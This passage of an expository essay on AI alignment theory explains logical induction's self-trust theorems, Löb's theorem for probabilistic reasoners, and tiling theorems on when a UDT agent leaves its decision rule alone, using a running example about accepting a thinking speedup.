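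Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 10, the trader was never down by more than $5. After that, it makes 50 cents a day without risk. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose it buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents each and ten in ψ at 30 cents each, which costs $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, the shares are together worth at least $10, even if nobody ever proves either sentence separately.

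A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. This weakens the usual requirement that an agent not be open to a Dutch book. The usual requirement is too strict for an agent with limited computation, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem the agent doesn't can take its money. A logical inductor can also lose money, but it can't lose an unlimited amount to an efficient trader whose own risk is bounded.

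Demski and Garrabrant's reasoner, whose probabilities keep swinging as it proves more theorems, would not meet this condition. If a probability kept moving between 0.3 and 0.7, a trader could buy at 30 cents, sell at 70, and gain 40 cents each time. A logical inductor's probability for every sentence therefore settles on a final value, and these final values agree with each other and with all the theorems.

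Long before that, the inductor learns patterns it cannot yet check. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the inductor comes to expect one of those numbers from runs it has no time to carry out. If distant digits of pi are hard to predict, it learns to give each one a 10 per cent chance of being 7.

The inductor also learns to trust its own proof system for proofs of limited length. Any computable function, however fast it grows, can set the limit in symbols for each day *n*. If the system is consistent, the inductor's probability that no proof within that day's limit leads to a contradiction approaches 1 as *n* grows. The inductor never becomes certain that the system is consistent for proofs of every length, but an agent can search only a limited number of proofs even after a speedup, so this is the kind of confidence it needs. A consistent system can still prove false things, however.

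### How the algorithm finds the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. They begin with a market that has only one trader:

1. For any set of prices, see what the trader would buy and sell. Raise the price of everything it would buy and lower the price of everything it would sell, without going above $1 or below $0.
2. The trader's orders must change continuously as prices change. A theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer then guarantees that this adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit.
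3. Search through sets of fractional prices until one comes close enough to limit the trader's possible gain on day *n* to 1/2ⁿ dollars. Its total gain over all days is then less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which is $1.

The algorithm lists every efficient trader and combines them into one firm, adding another trader each day. It limits each trader's losses and gives later traders less weight, so if any trader could exploit the market, the others' losses could not cancel its gains, and the firm could exploit the market too. But the algorithm sets prices so that the firm can never gain more than $1, which means no efficient trader can exploit the market.

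Continuity prevents paradoxes like Yudkowsky's. Take a sentence that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell whenever it was not, it would trade at every price. A trader whose orders change continuously with the price can't switch from buying to selling without a price at which it does neither. Over time, the inductor's prices for such sentences approach 50 cents, and no efficient trader can tell which side of 50 cents they will fall on.

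### Three theorems about later beliefs

Because a program calculates the prices, the inductor can reason about its own future prices without knowing what they will be. Suppose a speedup takes it from day *n* to a later day *m* = *f*(*n*), where *f* gives the later day for each starting day.

Let X₁, X₂, ... be quantities between 0 and 1 whose definitions a program can write down efficiently, though computing their values may take much longer. Eₙ(X) is the inductor's expected value for X on day *n*. It is the average of that day's prices for "X > 0", "X > 1/*n*", and so on, up to "X > (*n* − 1)/*n*".

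The first theorem, called expected future expectations, is

Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ)).

Here ≈ means the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The inductor's estimate today matches the estimate it expects to have later, because if it expected to raise its estimate, it would do so now.

The same holds for probabilities, with a sentence φₙ for each day. This is the theorem of no expected net update:

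Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Pₘ(φₙ)).

This is the weaker form of the Reflection principle, the rule about averages. It therefore does not rule out the overconfident agent that is equally likely to end up certain of "yes" or of "no" but is right only 55 per cent of the time.

A stronger version applies to selected cases. Let *w*ₘ be a weight between 0 and 1 that an efficient program can calculate from the prices up to day *m*, and that changes continuously with them. Then

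Eₙ(Xₙ · *w*ₘ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ) · *w*ₘ).

For the overconfident agent, let X be 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". Let the weight be 1 when the agent comes back sure of "yes" and 0 when it comes back sure of "no". The left side is the probability that it comes back sure of "yes" and is right, or 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275. The right side is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The two sides differ, so a logical inductor can't go on expecting this kind of overconfidence from itself.

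It also follows that the inductor expects its later probabilities to be at least as accurate as its present ones, in the limit. Let *p* be its present probability for a sentence, *q* its later probability, and inaccuracy the squared distance from the sentence's truth value, 1 or 0. The expected inaccuracy of *p* is *p* − *p*². If *f* always increases with *n*, *q* can serve as the weight, and the expected inaccuracy of *q* is about *p* − E(*q*²). Because the expected value of *q* is *p*, E(*q*²) is at least *p*². If *p* is 0.5 and *q* will be 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, the expected inaccuracy falls from 0.25 to 0.09.

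The self-trust theorem, which is Theorem 4.12.4 in the paper, is

Eₙ(1(φₙ) · Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > *p*ₙ)) ≳ *p*ₙ · Eₙ(Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > *p*ₙ)).

The symbols that have not appeared before are:

- 1(φₙ), which is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false;
- *p*ₙ, a threshold that may depend efficiently and continuously on the prices up to day *n*;
- Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > *p*ₙ), a gradual test of whether the later probability is above the threshold. It is 0 up to *p*ₙ, rises in a straight line, and is 1 from *p*ₙ + δₙ onwards, where δₙ is a positive number as small as one likes;
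- ≳, which means that the left side can fall short of the right side only by an amount that shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

Dividing both sides by the expected value of the test gives, roughly,

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*.

This is very close to the simple form of Dorst's Trust principle. Suppose the inductor in the running example learned only that its later probability for "yes" would be above 0.9, and not how it would reach that probability. It would then value answering "yes" at 9 or more, compared with the 6 it gets by abstaining.

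The division gives a useful bound only when the later probability has a reasonable chance of passing the test. Suppose the inductor assigns a probability of 0.01 to its later probability being above 0.95, and the remaining error on that day is 0.005. The theorem then guarantees only that the left side is at least 0.95 × 0.01 − 0.005 = 0.0045. Dividing by 0.01 gives a conditional probability of at least 0.45, which is too low a bound to justify trusting the later opinion. The error eventually becomes small enough, but this takes longer for less likely outcomes.

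### How long the jump can be

In all these theorems, *f* must be a deferral function, which means that *f*(*n*) is greater than *n* and that a program can calculate *f*(*n*) in time polynomial in *f*(*n*). A trader that buys shares on day *n* to sell on day *f*(*n*) has to recognise day *f*(*n*) when it arrives, and it has more time to do this if that day is far off.

The definition puts no limit on the length of the jump. One million times *n* and 2ⁿ both qualify. For any computable function *g* with positive whole-number values, some deferral function grows faster. One example is *f*(*n*) equal to *n* plus *g*(*n*) plus the number of steps it takes to calculate *g*(*n*).

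The definition excludes a jump whose length is too hard to work out. Suppose the agent will return on day *n* + 1 if digit number 2ⁿ of pi is even, and on day *n* + 2 if it is odd. The jump is short, but no known method finds the digit fast enough.

A millionfold speedup is therefore well within the theorems' range. But it may not advance the inductor by many days, because later days generally require more computing. If each day took twice as many steps as the one before, a million times as much computing as the inductor had ever done would advance it only about 20 days, since 2²⁰ is just over a million.

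### Why trust has to be slightly blurred

Suppose φ is true if and only if the inductor's probability for φ on day *m* is below 0.5. If the inductor learns that this later probability will be at least 0.5, it can conclude that φ is false. It should then give φ a probability of 0, even though its probability on day *m* will be 0.5 or more. A rule that required exact trust would force the inductor to ignore this proof.

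The gradual test, which rises from 0 at 0.49 to 1 at 0.51, avoids the problem. By day *m*, the inductor's probability for φ will be extremely close to 0.5, and about equally likely to be just above or just below. The table compares the gradual test with an exact one.

| Later probability of φ | Is φ true? | Exact test: at least 0.5 | Gradual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4999 | Yes | 0 | 0.495 |
| 0.5001 | No | 1 | 0.505 |

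Only the second case passes the exact test, and φ is false there, so the probability of φ given a pass is 0. The gradual test gives both cases almost equal weight, so the weighted probability of φ is 0.495/(0.495 + 0.505) = 0.495, which is above the threshold of 0.49, as the theorem requires.

If the gradual test starts to rise at exactly 0.5, φ is false whenever the test gives more than 0, so the left side of the theorem is 0. The theorem still holds because the later probability gets so close to 0.5 that the right side shrinks to 0 as well.

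Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as the right kind of trust. The inductor defers to its later self on ordinary questions but can still recognise that it knows better when its later self faces a paradox. An agent would lose very little by blurring its trust this way. In the running example, it would abstain whether its later probability was 0.4999 or 0.5001.

### From the theorems to a particular offer

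In the abstract of a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) write that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". The theorems describe what happens as *n* grows without limit, whereas an offer of a speedup arrives on a particular day, so they do not show that an agent built around a logical inductor should accept every such offer.

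Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor whose probabilities are all set to 0 on day 23 is still a logical inductor, since one bad day cannot give a trader unlimited gains. The same is true of any finite number of bad days. Suppose an inductor's beliefs are worthless for the first billion days, and on day 1,000 it gets an offer that would take it to day 1,000,000. It might be sure that it would come back with the right answer, which is worth 10 in the running example, but be right only half the time and get 5 on average, which is less than it would have got by abstaining.

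There is no general formula for how long the agent must wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for every provable sentence, a day after which the inductor's probability would stay within any chosen distance of 1. Someone could then decide whether any sentence was provable by searching for a proof while checking for a probability that was too low after the calculated day. If the sentence were provable, the search would find a proof. If not, its probability would settle below 1, so for a small enough distance the check would find a probability that was too low. One of the two would always happen, which is impossible because no program can decide provability in general. This result is about individual theorems, but the self-trust theorem does not give a date either.

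The theorem is also weaker than it looks when applied to a single question. If the question has a provable answer, the inductor's probability will eventually approach 0 or 1 anyway, and by then the inductor doesn't need a speedup. The theorem is more informative about an endless series of questions, with a new one each day that the inductor cannot yet settle.

The agent could check its record on earlier questions. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the inductor keeps giving sentences in such a series a probability of about 0.8, and the proportion that are true converges, then that proportion converges to about 0.8. A good record is some evidence that the agent is past the days when its probabilities are unreliable, but it does not prove that the next question will be like the earlier ones.

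The theorems also assume that the later beliefs come from the same program, working from the same growing list of theorems. A speedup meets this condition if it accelerates the deductive process along with the market. A proof of the run could show that nobody had tampered with the program or the list, but the theorems would still not justify trusting a different reasoner, even a more powerful one.

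The formula doesn't show that an agent will keep its goals. The quantity Xₙ can be the utility of an outcome, and Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate one of the theorems with the value of a bundle of goods. But the same quantity appears on both sides of the formula, just as the utilities in Good's proof were the same before and after the observation. An agent could later have excellent estimates of what its old utility function would recommend but no longer care about following those recommendations.

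A logical inductor improves its probabilities for all sentences together rather than choosing which to think about, and Garrabrant and colleagues see no obvious way to direct it towards a particular one. After a speedup, the agent in the running example might have better opinions on many other questions and still give "yes" a probability of 0.5. It would then abstain and get 6, as it would have without the speedup.

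Finally, the theorems do not cover choices, including those that affect whether the agent's beliefs turn out to be true. Suppose the agent will succeed at a task worth 10 units if it is confident of success, and will fail and get 0 if it is not. Whether it expects to succeed or fail, it will be right, so it could trust its later beliefs equally well in both cases. It therefore needs a decision rule to rank the first case higher.

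## 2013 to 2026: theorems on when an agent leaves its decision rule alone

During a speedup, an agent could rewrite the rule it uses to make choices. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents act only on proofs, and Löb's theorem makes it hard for them to trust themselves not to rewrite the rule badly. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong noticed that the theorem does not extend to agents that reason with probabilities.

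Löb's theorem does not hold if "provable" is replaced by "has probability at least 0.9". Take a system that assigns probabilities to sentences and knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. It can prove that 0 = 1 is false, so it can prove that its probability for "0 = 1" is below 0.9. It can therefore prove the sentence "if my probability for '0 = 1' is at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", because the first half is provably false. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the system would also have to prove that 0 = 1. A purely proof-based system can't take the corresponding step, because proving that it will never prove "0 = 1" would mean proving its own consistency.

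The usual proof of Löb's theorem fails for a system that knows its own probabilities only to within a tiny margin. It fails at the step where the system proves that it has proved something. The proof needs the same probability threshold both times, but the system can be sure only that it met a slightly lower one.

This removes an obstacle, but Armstrong did not derive a reason for the agent to trust itself. Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport try to supply one in *Understanding Trust*, using mathematical sketches. In a comment under *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski says he has lost interest in the approach through Löb's theorem because results about probabilities look strong enough and need solutions that look less suspicious.

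### Trustor and trustee

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport compare two moments of decision, the trustor and the trustee. The trustor trusts the trustee if, given a particular set of modifications it could make, it would not prefer to modify the trustee. Usually the two are the same agent at different times, but they could also be a person and an AI system.

In this model, a policy gives one act for each observation, and an observation includes everything the agent remembers. Some acts are self-modifying, meaning they force the agent to respond in a certain way to other observations. Each self-modifying act has an ordinary counterpart that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to do so. Every policy π therefore has an effective policy, eff(π), which produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification.

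The model also requires a fair world, where a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective policy. An agent can lose utility for walking east, because it could walk somewhere else, but not for running on one kind of processor instead of another. Without some assumption like this, the theorem could not hold, since agents might lose utility simply for not modifying themselves.

For UDT 1.1, the version of updateless decision theory that chooses a whole policy at once, the theorem then takes one line. Fairness gives

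E(*u* | π\* = π) = E(*u* | π\* = eff(π)),

where π\* is the agent's own policy. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is an equally good one that does not, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport call this result "not very satisfying". The agent settles every response in advance with one enormous calculation, so it never has to trust one of its decisions when making another. Under the Vingean principle, theorists should avoid this situation, and an agent with limited computing power could not choose this way.

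UDT 1.0 is more promising because it chooses each response separately, without knowing what the others will be. A quick theorem for it assumes that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses also looks at least as good as the agent's own response when the agent considers it alone. The effective policy is as good as the agent's own, so its ordinary acts must look at least as good as the self-modifying acts they replace. But the agent trusts itself here only because the theorem assumes the agent thinks its decisions are good.

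### The theorem for UDT 1.0

In the main theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision rule, as this example with two observations shows. Suppose the agent in the running example will face its yes-or-no question in the evening, when it can submit a machine's answer or abstain. In the morning it can either prepare the machine or rest. Preparing it uses up 1 unit of utility. The machine is always right if prepared and right half the time otherwise. By evening the agent will have forgotten which it chose. The table gives the expected utility of each pair of choices.

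| Morning | Submit in the evening | Abstain in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 9 | 5 |
| Rest | 5 | 6 |

In the morning the agent can also modify itself by locking in one of the two evening responses while it prepares or rests, which gives it four self-modifying acts.

Let *o* be the morning observation and *o*′ the evening one. The proof uses three expected values, all calculated from the agent's prior credences:

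- V(*a*) = E(*u* | π\*(*o*) = *a*), the value of the morning act *a*;
- W(*b*) = E(*u* | π\*(*o*′) = *b*), the value of the evening response *b*;
- V(*a*, *b*) = E(*u* | π\*(*o*) = *a* and π\*(*o*′) = *b*), the value of the pair.

It also uses two descriptions of an evening response. J is the response in the best pair, the *b* for which the maximum of V(*a*, *b*) over ordinary morning acts *a* is highest. K is the response UDT 1.0 will pick in the evening, the *b* with the highest W(*b*). The agent can understand both descriptions without having worked out which response each one refers to. V(*a*, "J") is the value of *a* if all the agent knows about its evening response is that it will be J.

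For a self-modifying act *m*, let *m*′ be its ordinary counterpart and *b*ₘ the response it locks in. The maxima over *a* below cover only ordinary morning acts.

| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | *m* forces π\*(*o*′) = *b*ₘ and nothing else; *o*′ ≠ *o*; *b*ₘ is an ordinary act | Each modification fixes one response to one other observation, and cannot force further modifications. |
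| Fine-Grained Fairness | V(*m*) = V(*m*′, *b*ₘ) | Locking in a response is worth the same as acting normally and giving that response anyway. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | maxₐ V(*a*, "J") ≥ max_b maxₐ V(*a*, *b*) | Knowing only that it will choose the evening half of the best pair, the agent expects at least the value of the best pair. |
| Action Coordination | P(K = J) = 1 | The agent is certain that the evening response that looks best alone also belongs to the best pair. |
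| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | P(π\*(*o*′) = K) = 1 | The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 in the evening, whatever that leads it to do. |

The theorem is that, under these assumptions, an agent using UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying act. The proof shows step by step that V(*m*) is no greater than the value of the best ordinary act. The last column works through these steps for the act of resting while locking in "abstain".

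| Step | Reason | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V(*m*) | The modification | 6 |
| = V(*m*′, *b*ₘ) | Fine-Grained Fairness | 6 |
| ≤ maxₐ V(*a*, *b*ₘ) | *m*′ is one of the ordinary acts | 6 |
| ≤ max_b maxₐ V(*a*, *b*) | *b*ₘ is one of the possible responses | 9 |
| ≤ maxₐ V(*a*, "J") | Faith in Joint Argmax | 9 |
| = maxₐ V(*a*, "K") | Action Coordination | 9 |
| = maxₐ V(*a*) | Knowledge of Decision Procedure | 9 |

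The best ordinary act is to prepare, which is worth 9 because the agent trusts itself to submit in the evening. Preparing while locking in "submit" is also worth 9, so the agent doesn't strictly prefer that either.

Action Coordination can fail even in this small example. Suppose the agent treats its two choices as independent and has a credence of 0.9 that it will prepare. Submitting is then worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6 and abstaining 5.1, so it will submit. If its credence that it will prepare is only 0.1, submitting is worth 5.4 and abstaining 5.9, so it will abstain. Given that it will abstain, preparing is worth 5 and resting 6. The agent would gain 3 units over resting if it prepared and locked in "submit", so it would be right to modify itself.

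In an appendix, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport give an alternative version of the theorem with a simpler coordination assumption, which is that learning one of the agent's responses must never change which other response is best. The example violates this assumption however confident the agent is, because submitting is best if it prepares and abstaining is best if it rests.

### Knowing how good a move will be

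Faith in Joint Argmax requires more than the agent expecting the best choice to be the best. Suppose the agent hasn't finished comparing the pairs. It is certain that it will choose J, but has a credence of 0.8 that J is "submit" and 0.2 that it is "abstain". By its own estimate, preparing is now worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2, while preparing and locking in "submit" is worth 9. It would therefore rather modify itself, even though it would in fact have submitted that evening without the modification.

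An agent that averages over the responses it thinks possible can satisfy the assumption only if it is certain that it will choose one of the best. This is easy in a table with four entries, which the agent can compare immediately, but it can't make that comparison in a realistic problem.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport admit that this is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They think it almost violates the Vingean principle. A chess problem captioned "White to win in three moves" gives the solver this kind of knowledge, but positions in an ordinary game have no such caption.

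They also point out that the proof puts one expectation inside another, so the agent's probabilities must refer to themselves. The system that Christiano and his colleagues found in 2013 might handle this, but nobody can run it. Reflective oracles, another tool from MIRI, let a computation look ahead to any computation's output, including its own. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski rejects them as a solution because an agent that can look up its successor's choices doesn't need to trust it.

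### What the theorem means for a speedup

Whether an agent strictly prefers to modify itself is a separate question from whether it wants more thinking. An agent that follows UDT 1.0 in this model already finds the best response, so, like the agents in Everitt and colleagues' theorem, it has no use for a speedup. The theorem about UDT 1.0 therefore gives the agent no reason to accept or refuse one.

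The theorem could still support part of the case for accepting the speedup. If its assumptions held at every decision during the speedup, the agent would never have a strict reason to rewrite its decision rule. The agent might still rewrite the rule if doing so were exactly as good as keeping it, and the theorem doesn't cover accidental changes.

The limit on modifications matters more, because each modification in the theorem alters the agent's response to only one observation. A new utility function, the change the agent has most reason to fear, would alter its responses to a vast number of observations at once. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport think it should be possible to relax this limit considerably, but expect some limit to remain for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because at any finite time most of the consequences are still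 to come.

### When thinking is the observation

A more realistic theorem would have to cover agents that are still uncertain about some mathematical truths. Logical induction is the natural starting point, but it fits badly with updateless decision theory (UDT), because a UDT agent acts on its prior and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski counts the need for a prior as a real drawback of UDT and asks which mathematical truths the prior should already include.

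Demski, Hsia and Rapoport hope that a bad prior need not do much harm, and illustrate this with a variation on counterfactual mugging. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees practice tosses before the real one. If there are ten practice tosses and all land heads, the probability that the next toss lands heads is 11/12.

If Omega bases the reward on what the agent would do after seeing those ten heads, a policy of paying in that case is worth 100 × 1/12 − 10 × 11/12, a loss of about $0.83, so the agent should refuse. Omega might instead base the reward on the agent's overall probability of paying, calculated before any practice tosses and across every sequence it could see. Paying after ten heads then adds to the reward even in cases where the practice tosses went differently, so the agent should pay no matter which sequence it sees.

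An updateless agent therefore uses the practice tosses if Omega uses them to make its prediction, and otherwise ignores them. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, acting on them unless it has a good reason not to.

This requires a notion of what the agent observes when it thinks. They suggest that it observes its complete list of beliefs at that moment, and a policy then assigns an act to every possible list. But a logical inductor prices only finitely many sentences on any one day. A sentence stating all those prices would be far longer than any of the priced sentences, so the inductor has no price for it.

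Sam Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction fills in the missing prices. It starts from a logical inductor whose prices obey the ordinary laws of probability on each day. Sentences that already have real prices count as small and all others as large. The construction keeps the small prices, apart from rounding, and sets the large ones by three further rules:

- Given that the price list on some later day will be Q, the probability of any sentence is whatever Q gives it.
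- Given the price lists for two later days, the probability is whatever the list for the later day gives it.
- Today's price for a sentence is the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by how likely each of tomorrow's lists is.

Suppose the price of "yes" is 0.5 today and will be either 0.9 or 0.4 tomorrow. The weights on these two outcomes must then be 0.2 and 0.8, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. When the agent sees tomorrow's list, it adopts the new price by ordinary conditioning, treating the result of its own thinking as a kind of evidence, like the result of a coin toss.

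The rule about a single later list is the full Reflection principle, which this agent obeys by construction. Taken literally, the principle is too strong for sentences about the agent's own prices, for the same reason that a logical inductor's trust in its later self has to be slightly inexact.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport acknowledge another gap. The agent can obey all the rules by being certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's. Whenever a price changed, the agent would be conditioning on something it had given probability 0, and its small beliefs, in which it does expect prices to move, would disagree with its large ones.

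They conjecture that further requirements would close the gap between small and large beliefs. One is that the expectation of A + B should equal the expectation of A plus that of B. Another, proposed by Martín Soto, is that an agent that believes something about every number should believe it about each particular number, however long the sentence about that number is. Soto and Demski had already built a version of UDT on logical induction in 2023, but it was not very good and yielded no theorem about self-modification.

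Eisenstat has a limited theorem for agents built on a logical inductor. It compares the agent's own future choices with those of another program that the agent could run instead for a fixed number of steps. As the inductor learns, the expected gain from switching shrinks to zero or becomes negative. The other program has to be simple enough for the agent to calculate its choices in advance, so the theorem doesn't cover a successor that thinks harder than the agent can.

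The number of steps also has to stay fixed, because small doubts about each step compound. Suppose a swimmer is sure she can reach an island if she keeps going, but only 99 per cent sure that she will carry on after each stretch. Reaching the island is worth 10, staying ashore is worth 6, and giving up on the way is worth 0. A swim of 50 stretches is then worth 6.05, so she should set out, but a swim of 60 is worth 5.47, so she should stay ashore. An agent facing two years of subjective thought has a great many such steps ahead of it.

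### Errors that shrink on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned draft online by June 2026, tries to replace the agent's perfect self-knowledge with estimates that improve. Its author is probably Eduard Kapelko, who wrote *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), an experiment on removing deception from a small language model. The draft is on the website of Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics who researches AI alignment and lists a paper on cyclic ablation among his projects.

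Its simplest result covers the case where Faith in Joint Argmax fails by at most ε, meaning that the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε. The chain of inequalities uses the assumption only once and no later step magnifies the error, so the agent's preference for any modification is also at most ε. In the example, the agent was only 80 per cent sure which evening response was best, so it valued preparing at 8.2 instead of 9. It expected to gain 0.8 by modifying itself, which is exactly the size of the error.

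The draft then has the agent face the same decisions repeatedly. The agent tests hypotheses that each recommend a pair of acts and promise a payoff, following a 2023 design by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer. Under the draft's conditions, the average error over all rounds so far approaches zero. Errors in the steps that use Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure add to the total, but their averages also approach zero.

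An agent's average error can approach zero even if it never stops making large errors. If the agent were wrong by 0.8 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it would make 11 such errors in the first 1,024 rounds, for an average of less than 0.01 per round. One of them could fall in the round when somebody offers a speedup.

The draft offers several ways to make the coordination step work. The main version assumes that the agent's morning choice doesn't change the probabilities of its evening responses, and that one morning act is best whatever the agent does in the evening. A weaker version drops the first assumption and requires only that the act the agent actually chooses is best against every evening response. The example satisfies neither version, since preparing is better before submitting and resting is better before abstaining. Both versions also assume that the act with the highest true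 value is an ordinary one, which comes close to assuming the result.

The agent's remaining option is to commit to exploring. It tries every ordinary pair of acts infinitely often, but spends a shrinking share of its time doing so. An agent that started out resting and abstaining would then discover that preparing and submitting is worth 9. It never has to try an irreversible modification, because under Fine-Grained Fairness each modification is worth the same as some ordinary pair it can try.

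This works only if the agent faces the decision repeatedly and the average payoffs stay the same. An agent could explore a series of short speedups, but it can't explore a two-year speedup that might make it lose its goals, because it might not be there afterwards to learn from the result.

The draft also depends on the additional requirements on beliefs that Demski, Hsia and Rapoport only conjecture to be enough, so it shifts part of the problem to those requirements instead of solving it. As in their theorem, a modification changes a single response. The draft values modifying and not modifying by the agent's prices in the same round. It doesn't address whether the agent should trust the prices it will have after more thought, which is what an agent considering a speedup most needs to know.

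### Stable self-distrust

Each of these theorems either rules out bad coordination between an agent's earlier and later selves or assumes that the agent can learn to escape it. Such coordination can be stable even when no self makes a mistake. In the example, the agent that expects to rest will abstain in the evening, and because it will abstain, resting is its best choice. Its beliefs about itself are accurate and its goals never change, but it gets 6 instead of 9.

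People fall into similar patterns. Someone who doubts that they will work hard tomorrow may stay up late working tonight. The next day they are too tired to do much, which confirms the doubt.

An endless game shows how much an agent can lose this way. Each day the agent chooses an act worth 10, 6 or 0, and each day counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Its policy is to choose the act worth 6 as long as it has always done so, and to choose the act worth 0 forever after if it ever does anything else. If today's self chooses the 6, it can expect a total of 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60. If it takes the 10, it gets nothing afterward, so its total is 10. It therefore chooses the 6, as does every later self, each correctly predicting what the others would do. Taking the 10 every day would have given a total of 100.

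Here the agent's earlier and later selves share one utility function and discount consistently. An earlier self's distrust of a later one therefore can't come from the cause economists often give, a kind of discounting that makes people reverse their plans as the time to act approaches.

However, if one self did take the 10, the next would have no reason to carry out the punishment, since the act worth 0 gains it nothing. Game theorists call such a threat not credible, and many of their standard solutions rule it out. But a self deeply committed to the routine might punish anyway, as people sometimes do out of vengefulness, and then the distrust would hold. One conjecture is that a shared identity can also help the agent. A recovering alcoholic may stay sober because sobriety has become part of who they are, without calculating how one drink would affect their predictions about themselves.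 There is no theorem yet about which identities would have this effect.

The pattern of resting and abstaining is harder to dismiss, because each choice is the best reply to the other. More thinking about the same beliefs would only confirm it, but a message would help. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), Demski recounts that Scott Garrabrant became excited about improving the theorems by letting separate instances of UDT communicate. In the example, the morning self could leave a note saying whether it had prepared the machine. It would have no motive to lie, since both selves want the same thing and a false note would lead to the wrong response. The evening self could then submit after "prepared" and abstain after "rested", so the morning self would prepare and get 9. In the endless game, a note about the past would add nothing, since every self already knows the whole history.
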